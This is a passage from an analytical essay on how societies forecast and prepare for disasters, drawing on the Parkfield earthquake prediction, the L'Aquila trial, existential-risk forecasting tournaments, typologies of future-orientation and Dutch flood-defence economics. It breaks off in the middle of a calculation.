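Seismologists can't measure the stress deep in a fault as directly as astronomers measure an orbit, so they rely more on past events. At Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in central California, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) estimated a 95 percent chance that the next one would strike between 1985 and 1993.

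An official council of experts endorsed the forecast, the first earthquake prediction it had approved, and researchers installed instruments around Parkfield to record the fault's last movements before it broke. The predicted earthquake, of magnitude 6, struck in September 2004, more than eleven years after the deadline.

The 95 percent figure depended on leaving out the 1934 earthquake, which came only 12 years after the previous one. Bakun and Lindh left it out on the basis of a physical model, in which they assumed that stress builds up at a constant rate, that the same patch of fault breaks at a set level of stress, and that each earthquake releases the same amount. The NEPEC Working Group, which reviewed the forecast for the council, attributed the forecast's narrow range of dates to these assumptions.

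The effect of the omission is easy to calculate. The five gaps between the earthquakes are 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a standard deviation of about 7.2 years. If gaps follow a bell curve, the usual 95 percent range for the next gap is

21.8 ± 2.78 × 7.2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 22 ± 22 years

where 2.78 is the multiplier for so small a sample. The next earthquake could then have come at any time from 1966 to 2010. That range includes the 2004 earthquake, but it is too wide for anyone who needs a date.

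*The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) points out another, simpler mistake. The forecast gave a range of dates with limits on both sides, although by 1985 everyone knew that the earthquake had not come early. The appropriate range had only an upper limit, October 1991.

The working group's estimates of the earthquake's probability clustered around 10 percent a year. At that rate, eleven more years without the earthquake had a probability of 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent, so the wait until 2004 would not have been surprising. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that Bakun and Lindh deserve no credit even for the place and size, because the earthquake differed in character from the one they had predicted and chance alone could account for it.

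The lack of a precise date in a forecast hardly matters for some purposes. An engineer designing a bridge near Parkfield needs to know only that it will probably face a magnitude 6 earthquake during its life, but a mayor deciding whether people should sleep at home tonight needs to know whether an earthquake is likely within hours.

### "No danger" in L'Aquila

Officials in L'Aquila, in central Italy, faced the mayor's problem in 2009. After about two months of small tremors, a stronger one of magnitude 4.1 struck the city on 30 March. The head of Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of its expert advisers, the Major Risks Committee, for the next day.

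According to Science Chronicle (2016), the scientists at that meeting raised the possibility of a major earthquake without claiming that one would happen. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told the public that there was "no danger" and that the tremors were helpfully releasing energy. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

The remark about energy was bad physics. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take

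10^(1.5 × (6.3 − 4.1)) ≈ 2,000

tremors of magnitude 4.1 to release as much energy as the earthquake that followed.

An honest official would still have struggled to describe the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a severe earthquake is normally 1 in 100,000 in any week and that tremors like these raise it to 1 in 1,000. The danger has increased a hundredfold, but the city still has a 99.9 percent chance of a week without a severe earthquake. An official who evacuated 70,000 people every time the chance reached that level would order about a thousand evacuations for each severe earthquake. But a family in an old stone house can spend a few nights in the car with little trouble, and the prosecution later argued that official reassurance had persuaded people to stay indoors. De Bernardinis would have done better to give people the probability, or even a rough comparison,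 and let them decide.

In October 2012 a court convicted all seven defendants, six scientists and De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad thought the court was punishing their colleagues for failing to predict an earthquake. Judge Marco Billi denied this and wrote that the defendants had failed to analyse the threat properly. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the scientists' lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and the deaths. The appeal court cleared the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court upheld both decisions.

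The argument over blame continued in the civil courts. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* describes a later ruling that denied compensation to the families of seven students who had died, because the judges found that the students had been incautious. In Luhmann's terms, the judges treated the earthquake as a risk the students had taken, while the families saw it as a danger officials had exposed the students to.

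### When the argument is less reliable than the number

Seismologists can check an estimate of 1 in 1,000 against what followed similar tremors elsewhere. For a catastrophe that has never happened, experts sometimes offer figures a million times smaller, with no cases to compare. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such figures deserve suspicion even when the experts are excellent. A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

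P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given".

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader thinks that only one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious flaw. The reader also thinks that, if this one is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

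which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same correction would leave the 3.1 percent for 2024 YR4 practically unchanged, so the problem is peculiar to very small estimates.

A flaw rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but they have made them when the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

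Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, feared that its collisions might create a hypothetical form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying stars, and calculated a risk below 2 in a billion per year. Their calculation needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk they had calculated.

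Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument, which had not accounted for the fact that only survivors can examine the record. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year.

So finding the flaw did not lead to a higher estimate, which points to the weakest part of the formula, P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Nobody knows what value to give it, as Ord and colleagues admit. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, their example comes to 2 in a billion, only double the report's figure. The formula shows convincingly that a tiny estimate cannot settle a question, but it doesn't supply a better estimate.

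If a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, a flaw in its reasoning could mean that the danger is much greater, but there is almost no room for it to be smaller. With an estimate of 50 percent, a flaw could equally mean that the danger is smaller. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so is harmless, because without a plausible mechanism the world is just as likely to end if someone does not drop it. Very small probabilities can also be reliable. Lottery operators can trust odds of one in many millions because they design the draw themselves and can test it repeatedly.

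The best remedy for an argument that might fail is a second one that does not depend on it. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva argued that any microscopic black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that if they did not, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two fully independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Physicists who share training and theory rarely produce fully independent arguments, so the real gain is smaller.

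Ord and colleagues praised this analysis but did not think it enough. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires

P(X|not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the two physicists who wrote the analysis, was less worried. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence, even if the equations do imply it.

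### Asking people for a number

For dangers with neither a long record nor a well-tested theory, a planner who wants a probability has to ask people for their judgement. Forecasting tournaments normally show whose judgement to trust by scoring many predictions once the outcomes are known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that this works badly for existential risk, because the outcomes come too slowly and researchers have few good substitutes for them.

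The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round these problems with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who had made accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be scored in time to reward participants, the organisers also paid people for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

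Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked experts and superforecasters how likely catastrophe and human extinction were by 2100. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about artificial intelligence and least about nuclear war. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because there was little risk that events would soon prove them wrong.

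Participants had more ordinary explanations. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one said he had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then, and another would have preferred calls to long written threads. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out.

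The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when the researchers asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave different examples. An employee of the institute argued that people used to thinking in probabilities should be less easily swayed, but nobody had tested by how much. Nathaniel Cooke objects more generally that people base important decisions on such very informal estimates. He wants them to work out who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and how they could respond. Planners can use those details to decide what to fix, which they can't do with only an estimate such as 6 percent.

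By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and both much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated progress in artificial intelligence. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given an 8.6 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

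The median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. This accuracy is of little use to anyone planning for a catastrophe, because a rule that always predicts no change is accurate only until the catastrophe happens.

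The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters leaned towards high or low estimates of long-term risk, and found no consistent link. More questions fall due in 2030, but the large disagreement will be hard to settle by waiting. If each group's risk of catastrophe were spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' figure would mean about 0.29 percent a year and the superforecasters' about 0.12 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would then favour the superforecasters by a factor of

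(0.9988 ÷ 0.9971)¹⁰ ≈ 1.02

which is almost nothing. A single catastrophe would favour the experts by a factor of about 2.4.

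## What do four modes leave out, and how do rival typologies divide the ground?

A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 6 percent is trying to be accurate. People also talk about the future to compare several possible courses, to win support for a project, or to frighten others into preventing what they describe. Chateauraynaud calls these uses foresight, promise and prophecy, and they are the obvious additions to the four modes. In science fiction, his eighth regime, a writer doesn't have to check an imagined world against the known one. Science fiction can supply striking images, such as the killer nanorobots in Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, but societies rarely use it to organise a response.

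### Foresight and promise

People who practise foresight describe several possible futures without picking the most likely one. In October 2021 RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage electricity grid, published six routes to a carbon-neutral power supply by 2050, three with new nuclear reactors and three without. A minister can compare their costs without knowing which is most probable. According to Andersson (2015), foresight became a form of state expertise in France in the 1960s, as French and American experts exchanged ideas about the long term, and it drew considerably on business management.

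Critics complain that scenarios multiply until nobody can choose between them. Scenarios can also be too alike to be useful. Chateauraynaud's Namur slides reproduce two about oil, one "grey" and one "black", in which the rich countries of the OECD grow by an average of 1.57 and 1.53 percent a year between 2010 and 2050. Over 40 years the difference comes to

(1.0157 ÷ 1.0153)⁴⁰ ≈ 1.016

so the black future is less than 2 percent poorer than the grey one. Anyone planning for a serious oil shock would learn little from these growth figures.

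The typology has no separate mode for foresight, but this is not a serious gap. Its definition of anticipation includes action based on scenarios, and it doesn't need to cover scenarios that nobody acts on, because they are not yet responses.

Promises are harder to fit into the four modes. Since the 1990s sociologists such as Harro van Lente have studied how claims about future technology attract money and allies. They call these claims "expectations", but the claims are far more hopeful than the mode of that name. In van Lente's account, researchers first claim that a technology will solve some problem. If funders and firms accept the claim, it becomes a requirement, because the researchers have to deliver and rival firms invest for fear of falling behind. Moore's law is the usual example of a promise that succeeded. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number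 of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chipmakers set their timetables by the forecast, which helped to make it come true.

Other promises mainly lead to postponement, which Chateauraynaud treats as typical of the regime. One of his examples is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they hoped to start it in 2016. They later moved the date to 2025, and in 2024 the project announced that research would begin in 2034.

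Societies can also organise their response to danger around a promise. Many governments' climate plans depend on removing far more carbon dioxide from the air later this century than machines can remove today. Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argued in 2020 that each successive climate target had come with a newly promised technology, and that these promises had made it easier to delay cutting emissions. None of the four modes describes this well, which is a good reason to add promise to the list. A ministry that counts on future carbon removal is not watching for a disaster and has not prepared for one. Its models may include removal, but usually as an assumption rather than a forecast.

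### A prophecy meant to fail

In Chateauraynaud's table, prophets claim to see what habit keeps other people from seeing, and they use words such as "inevitably". Some prophecies are cheerful, but a prophet of doom usually hopes to be wrong. Rachel Carson, for example, wrote *Silent Spring* (1962), a warning about pesticides, to prevent the spring she described. *Sociologie des changements environnementaux* (2017) describes her book as a prophecy that led part of the American public to imagine environmental disaster.

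The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (2010) defends this kind of speech in *Penser les événements extrêmes*. He calls it *catastrophisme éclairé*, or enlightened doomsaying, a name he says he chose to provoke. He justifies it by appealing to the judgement of later generations, arguing that people today can imagine their descendants saying "too late" and act while there is still time.

Dupuy thinks people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't believe it. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Dupuy blames the usual picture of time, in which the future branches like a tree. As long as one safe branch remains, people can tell themselves the future will follow it.

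In the Bible story of Jonah, a prophecy fails because people believe it. God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in 40 days. Jonah runs away, but when he finally delivers the message, the people repent and God spares the city. Dupuy thinks Jonah ran away because he foresaw this result. The prophecy could be read as a conditional warning that Nineveh would fall only if nobody changed, but Dupuy considers such warnings too weak, because listeners can go back to hoping for the safe outcome.

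An equation makes the problem clearer. Let g(x) be what happens if everyone believes forecast x. A forecast can come true after everyone has believed it only if

x = g(x)

Dupuy's example of a forecast that meets this condition is French economic planning after the Second World War. Suppose, to invent some figures, that when planners announce growth of x percent, firms invest enough to produce growth of 2 + 0.5x percent. An announcement of 4 percent then comes true, since 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Jonah cannot make a forecast that comes true when people believe it, because they prevent the disaster if they expect it and suffer it if they believe they are safe.

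Dupuy calls the planners' way of thinking "projected time". People treat the future as fixed, much like the past, and bring it about by reacting to it. He wants them to see a catastrophe as their fate too, because he doubts they will otherwise take it seriously enough to act. He likes to retell a story by the philosopher Günther Anders, in which Noah dresses in mourning for the people who will die in tomorrow's flood. That evening some of them come to help build the ark, so that his prediction will become false.

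But if the flood is fated, Noah's neighbours have no reason to try to prevent it, and if they succeed, it was never fated. Dupuy answers that the prophet should not give the catastrophe a date. People can then put it off, perhaps for a very long time, but it will come if they relax. He adds that a statement about what must happen can be true when it is made and become false once the danger has passed.

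He also draws on nuclear deterrence. If deterrence were certain to work, nuclear war would have no place in the future and leaders would have no reason to fear it. In his view, the chance of accidental war, however small, keeps them careful.

A disaster that people can reduce but not eliminate does satisfy the equation. Suppose that after a forecast of x deaths, for any x up to 112, people take precautions that leave 900 − 8x dead. Without a warning, 900 people die, but a forecast of 100 deaths comes true even after everyone has acted on it. But people would have to regard those 100 deaths as fixed, even though a little more effort would save them.

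Leaving out the date makes the theory more consistent but also harder to refute with evidence, as with the influenza pandemic that experts kept expecting. This would hardly bother Dupuy, who thinks a theory of time has to be consistent and useful but doesn't have to be true.

There is little evidence that doomsaying is useful. Canabate describes a workshop in November 2019 for about 40 people, mainly from French public bodies and environmental groups. Most thought that frightening stories had the best chance of prompting action. Several warned that fear was not enough, and that when it did prompt action, people generally adapted to the coming damage and did less to prevent it. These were the opinions of a small group, and the organisers' test found nobody in it with strong faith in technical progress and growth.

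The American writer Douglas Rushkoff met an extreme case of adaptation when five wealthy men invited him to talk about the future of technology. One was building a bunker, and they discussed at length how to control their guards after society collapsed. They believed in the catastrophe and were spending their money on escaping it. Dupuy's theory requires people to act together on a shared picture of the future, but people who believe in the danger may not do so.

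Prophecy mostly persuades people to adopt one of the four modes. Many of Carson's readers, for example, demanded controls on pesticides, which are a form of anticipation. Omitting prophecy therefore matters less than omitting promise.

### What other typologies sort

Graf and Herzog (2016), in *Von der Geschichte der Zukunftsvorstellungen zur Geschichte ihrer Generierung*, start from a different question, how people in the twentieth century produced their ideas of the future, and arrive at different categories. "Futures of expectation" include ideologies whose followers were sure that a better world was coming, so "expectation" again means something other than waiting for a disaster such as a flood. "Futures of creation" are mainly plans, with deadlines and responsible offices. People describe "futures of risk" in order to prevent them, a practice that comes from military planning, insurance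 and engineering. "Futures of conservation" concern things people want to preserve, such as the sites on UNESCO's World Heritage list.

The same hope can belong to several of these categories. Graf and Herzog's example is ending hunger, which people have imagined as a by-product of communism, as a target in a development plan, and as an ideal to guide prevention. Their single category of risk includes most of what the four modes cover, so their scheme is too coarse for comparing an evacuation with a flood forecast. But their category of conservation includes work that the four modes miss because it isn't a response to any particular event. A curator who wants a temple to last another thousand years, for example, has to decide what is worth keeping before asking what threatens it.

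François Ewald's typology is about who has to provide against misfortune. In the nineteenth century, people were expected to practise *prévoyance*, or "providence" in the old sense of thrift, by saving for bad times and bearing their own bad luck. Prevention came with social insurance. Once statisticians could count accidents at work, lawmakers could treat them as a regular cost of industry, and a French law of 1898 made employers compensate injured workers without proof of fault. Precaution followed in the late twentieth century, for harm that scientists could neither measure nor rule out. *Petit glossaire du futur pour une lecture démocratique de notre avenir* quotes Ewald's remark that precaution requires people to take seriously even the wildest hypotheses and the warnings of both true and false prophets, since nobody can easily tell them apart.

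Ewald's categories concern who pays for a ruined house in the town below the volcano. It could be the family that should have saved, an insurance fund, or the council that allowed building on the valley floor while geologists were still arguing. The four modes leave this question out. Otherwise the two lists overlap considerably. Thrift resembles expectation, prevention relies on prediction, and precaution is a form of anticipation, but Ewald's list has no equivalent of emergency.

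The anthropologists Bryant and Knight study how people face the future in everyday life, without official plans or ministries. They describe six "orientations": anticipation, expectation, speculation, potentiality, hope and destiny. A shopkeeper in the town may hope that the mountain stays quiet and still regard an eruption as destiny. They also note that hope can turn to apathy, which an official who only counts masks and lookouts would miss. They acknowledge that their list is far from complete and that it can be hard to tell when expectation becomes anticipation. Their scheme is therefore better for understanding residents than for classifying institutions.

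### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Aaron Wildavsky compared only two strategies, anticipation and resilience, but he set out conditions for choosing between them. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), "anticipation" means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, which covers much of what the four-part typology calls prediction. "Resilience" means coping with unforeseen dangers once they have appeared, and learning from them.

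Wildavsky mainly opposed the demand that nobody try anything new until someone has proved it safe. He argued that many things are both dangerous and good for safety, so a rule against danger also prevents gains in safety. Joggers are more likely to have a heart attack during a run than at rest, but regular running lowers their overall risk. Vaccines injure a few people and save many more, and doctors could not have compared the harms and benefits if nobody had tried the vaccines. Precautions also cost money, and richer societies are generally healthier, so an expensive measure against a trivial danger may lead to deaths elsewhere.

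His other argument is about how little people can foresee. A barrier against one danger may be useless against the next, while money, knowledge and spare capacity are useful against most. Suppose that a ministry has a list of 50 possible dangers, and that five of them, all equally harmful, will actually strike. It can either prevent ten dangers completely or build general capacity that halves the damage from all of them. If it chooses the ten blindly, it will prevent on average

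5 × 10/50 = 1

of the five disasters. General capacity saves half the damage from each, which is worth 2.5 disasters. Prevention is the better choice only if forecasters can get at least three of the five into the ten.

Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to respond, as with floods on a well-measured river. He preferred resilience where they have neither kind of knowledge, as with a wholly new disease. Where they have only one, he recommended a mixture with more resilience than anticipation.

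Resilience requires people to survive their mistakes. The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power in 1980, objected that trial and error makes sense only if the errors are small and people notice them in time to correct them. A supporter of Wildavsky can reply that nobody knows beforehand which errors will be large, and that giving up a technology may be one of them. The reply is a good one about vaccines, but it doesn't help with an existential catastrophe. If one of the 50 dangers were existential, and the ministry had any idea which, it would have reason to try to prevent it even with poor forecasts.

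Wildavsky's resilience has no clear place among the four modes, and this omission is at least as serious as that of promise. A family's savings and a hospital's spare beds help in a catastrophe even if nobody was planning for one. They count as expectation only if someone keeps them for a danger that is sure to come. Anderson's "preparedness" is closer to resilience, but it still relies on officials who imagine disasters and plan for them.

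### Would two readers agree?

The four modes also overlap because their definitions use different criteria. Emergency is defined by how much time is left, and prediction by the kind of knowledge behind a decision. If forecasters give a hurricane a 90 percent chance of striking a city within 12 hours, the evacuation fits both definitions. Anticipation and prediction are also hard to separate when humanitarian agencies release money because a flood forecast has passed an agreed probability. The agencies call this "anticipatory action" and follow a plan made before the flood, but they base the decision on a calculated number.

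Chateauraynaud does not seem to regard his own regimes as exclusive either, since he combined several of them in his later list of four.

Asking questions in a fixed order would settle many of these cases. A researcher could take one decision at a time and first ask whether shortage of time governed it. If so, it is emergency. If not, the researcher would ask whether a different probability, size or date from a model would have changed the decision. If so, it is prediction, and the aid agency belongs here. Among the remaining decisions, acting on signs, scenarios or plans counts as anticipation, and keeping up a watch or a reserve counts as expectation. Anything else, such as a climate plan that counts on future carbon removal, goes under "other". If many cases ended up there, the list would need more modes.

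Statements are harder to sort than decisions. Chateauraynaud's slides include the example "soon, humans will no longer be able to live on this planet". A coder might call this prophecy, or prediction if it follows a page of climate data. The philosopher Florence Leray observes in *Prophecy, Ecology, and Future Studies* that since the Meadows report of 1972, people have often dismissed the most shocking predictions as apocalyptic prophecy. That report, *The Limits to Growth*, used a computer model to compare several possible courses for the world economy, so a coder could reasonably call it foresight as well. Scholars also disagree about how to classify precaution. Luca Pattaroni's *Petit glossaire du futur pour une lecture démocratique de notre avenir* lists it under predicting, while Chateauraynaud lists it under anticipation.

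An agreement test would show how serious the problem is. Two coders would sort the same decisions separately, and a researcher would compare their agreement with what chance alone would produce. Suppose that they agree on 70 of 100 decisions, and that each of them puts 40 under anticipation, 30 under prediction, 20 under emergency and 10 under expectation. By chance they would agree on a share of

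0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is then

(0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.57

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, an authority on this kind of research who uses a similar measure, recommends at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

Neither Chateauraynaud's 2012 slides nor Graf and Herzog's article reports such a test, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried one on the four modes. Prospéro and Marlowe, the programs Chateauraynaud used for his nanotechnology study, cannot replace the test. They can find every *bientôt* ("soon") in a collection of texts, but a reader still has to decide whether the writer was promising something or predicting it.

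Graf and Herzog offer their categories as an aid to asking questions and say that others could extend or refine them. The four modes can serve the same purpose without a test of whether different coders apply them in the same way. But anyone who wants to show that a society relied more on prediction in 2000 than in 1900 would need such a test, because a difference between coders could look like a change in the society.

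## How do societies move from one mode to another?

Dutch flood protection is a good case for studying a change of mode because people in the Netherlands have faced the same danger for about a thousand years. Roughly a quarter of the country lies below sea level. The Dutch began with expectation. From the thirteenth century, and earlier in some places, landholders formed water boards, local bodies that looked after dikes and drainage. Each landholder had to maintain a stretch of dike, usually in proportion to his land, and officials inspected the work at set times of year and fined anyone who neglected it. In some districts, a farmer who could no longer do his share had to stick a spade in the dike and leave, and whoever pulled it out took over both the land and the duty.

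According to the mathematician David van Dantzig in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), Dutch engineers had until a few decades earlier built dikes to withstand the highest flood known at each place. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* confirms that Dutch dikes had no specified level of safety before 1953. Dikes built this way protect people against a repeat of the highest known flood, whenever it comes, but they are not designed for a higher one.

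In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder offered an alternative based on 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam. He found that every extra 20 to 25 centimetres of height roughly halved the chance that the sea would reach that level. A government committee appointed in 1940 accepted that there was no practical upper limit to the height of a flood. War and reconstruction then took most of the country's money and attention, and many dikes in the south-west remained too low.

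On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm drove the North Sea over the Dutch dikes and broke them in 67 places. Water covered over 150,000 hectares, and more than 1,800 people died in the Netherlands. Van Dantzig puts the total loss at 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. For a few days the response depended on speed. When a dike gave way at Nieuwerkerk aan den IJssel, the mayor commandeered a barge and its skipper steered it into the gap, which kept the sea out of the most densely populated part of the country.

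Crews closed the breaches before winter. Within three weeks of the flood, the government had also appointed a group of engineers, the Delta Committee, to prevent another. In October one of its advisers asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, and van Dantzig and his colleagues had a provisional answer by December.

### How high should a dike be?

Van Dantzig looked for the height at which the cost of building plus the cost of future floods is smallest. In a simplified version of his model, raising a dike by h metres costs kh. The yearly chance of a flood starts at p₀ and falls to p₀e^(−αh), where α measures how quickly high water levels become rarer. A flood destroys property worth V. To cover such losses for ever, the state would need a fund whose yearly interest, at rate δ, equals the average yearly loss. The total cost is then

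C(h) = kh + p₀e^(−αh)V/δ

At the cheapest height, a little more dike costs exactly as much as it saves, so the derivative of C is zero:

k − αp₀e^(−αh)V/δ = 0

Solving for h gives

h* = (1/α) ln(αp₀V/(kδ))

Van Dantzig's cautious estimates were α = 2.6 per metre, p₀ = 0.0038 (about 1 in 260), V = 10 billion guilders, k = 42 million guilders per metre and δ = 0.02, which is the interest rate minus the growth of wealth. With these figures

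h* = (1/2.6) ln(2.6 × 0.0038 × 10¹⁰ ÷ (42 × 10⁶ × 0.02)) ≈ 1.83 metres

The dikes would rise from 4.25 to about 6.1 metres, and the yearly chance of a flood would fall to about 1 in 31,000. Raising them would cost 77 million guilders, excluding the fixed cost of starting work, and the fund to cover the remaining losses would need another 16 million. If nobody raised the dikes, the fund would need 1.9 billion.

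Because the best height depends on the logarithm of p₀, a tenfold error in p₀ changes it by only ln(10)/2.6 ≈ 0.89 metres. This was fortunate, because the reliable records began in 1888 and van Dantzig was using them to estimate floods that might come once in tens of thousands of years. He admitted that nothing guaranteed the pattern would hold for such rare floods.

He also had no good way to account for deaths. Doubling V to allow for them would add ln(2)/2.6 ≈ 0.27 metres to the dikes in the simplified formula, but it would value each life lost in 1953 at roughly a million guilders, far more than he thought anyone would accept as a general rule. Any acceptable sum would have raised the dikes by a barely noticeable amount. He concluded that the responsible authorities, not scientists, had to choose the figure.

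Van Dantzig's full model also allowed for sinking land and a rising sea. When he set every constant to its least favourable reasonable value and doubled V, he got a dike height of 6.73 metres. He thought this too pessimistic and suggested about 6 metres. His method was predictive, but choosing the worst reasonable values is precautionary.

In its final report of 1960, the Delta Committee chose a lower standard. Dikes around central Holland would have to withstand a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and those on less populated stretches of coast a level with a chance of 1 in 4,000. Van Dantzig's revised version of Wemelsfelder's pattern was

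height in metres = 2.03 − 0.75 log₁₀(yearly chance)

A height of 5.03 metres corresponds to a chance of 1 in 10,000, and 6 metres to about 1 in 200,000. The two heights are not strictly comparable, because the committee wanted dikes to hold at its level with some margin, whereas van Dantzig's was the level at which they might break. The calculation still informed the legal standard, but did not determine it.

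The standard then stayed in use for longer than the reasoning behind it justified. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, an official Dutch economic study, called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig had allowed for economic growth but still aimed for the same flood probability after each round of building. If the property behind a dike grows in value by 2 percent a year, the expected loss at the same flood probability doubles after 35 years. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, therefore recommends keeping the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, under certain conditions, so that richer areas get safer dikes over time. In a later model, *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*, the cheapest plan is a regular series of height increases.

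### Several routes instead of one height

A regular series still requires knowing how fast the sea will rise. Van Dantzig estimated that the dikes were sinking relative to the sea by about 0.7 metres a century, and called the figure very uncertain. The uncertainty is larger today, because the rise depends on future emissions and on how quickly Antarctic ice melts, and it cannot be determined from records of past tides.

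Other events had shown the limits of calculating one best dike height. The Delta Committee wanted to close the Eastern Scheldt, a sea inlet in the south-west, with a solid dam. Fishers and conservationists protested, and Van Dantzig's formula did not account for harm to oysters or salt marshes. In the 1970s the government decided to build a barrier with gates that close only in storms, at a cost of about 2.5 billion euros. In 1995 high rivers forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes. The dikes held, but the government then began a programme of about 2.3 billion euros to give rivers more room instead of relying only on higher dikes.

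In 2007 the government appointed a second Delta Committee, this time not in response to a disaster. It advised planners to allow for a sea-level rise of 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100, and estimated that its proposals would cost 1.2 to 1.6 billion euros a year until 2050. This advice led to the Delta Programme, which has its own commissioner and fund. The programme uses adaptation pathways, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013.

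Planners who use adaptation pathways first list the possible measures, such as higher dikes, a new storm barrier or sea locks, and work out the conditions in which each would no longer be good enough. They then map the routes from one measure to the next and note which early choices would rule out later ones. They also agree on which measurements to watch (signposts) and the values at which they will start preparing the next measure (triggers).

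Suppose, to invent some figures, that a storm barrier works until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and that replacing it takes 15 years. If the sea rises by r centimetres a year, work has to begin when the rise reaches

50 − 15r

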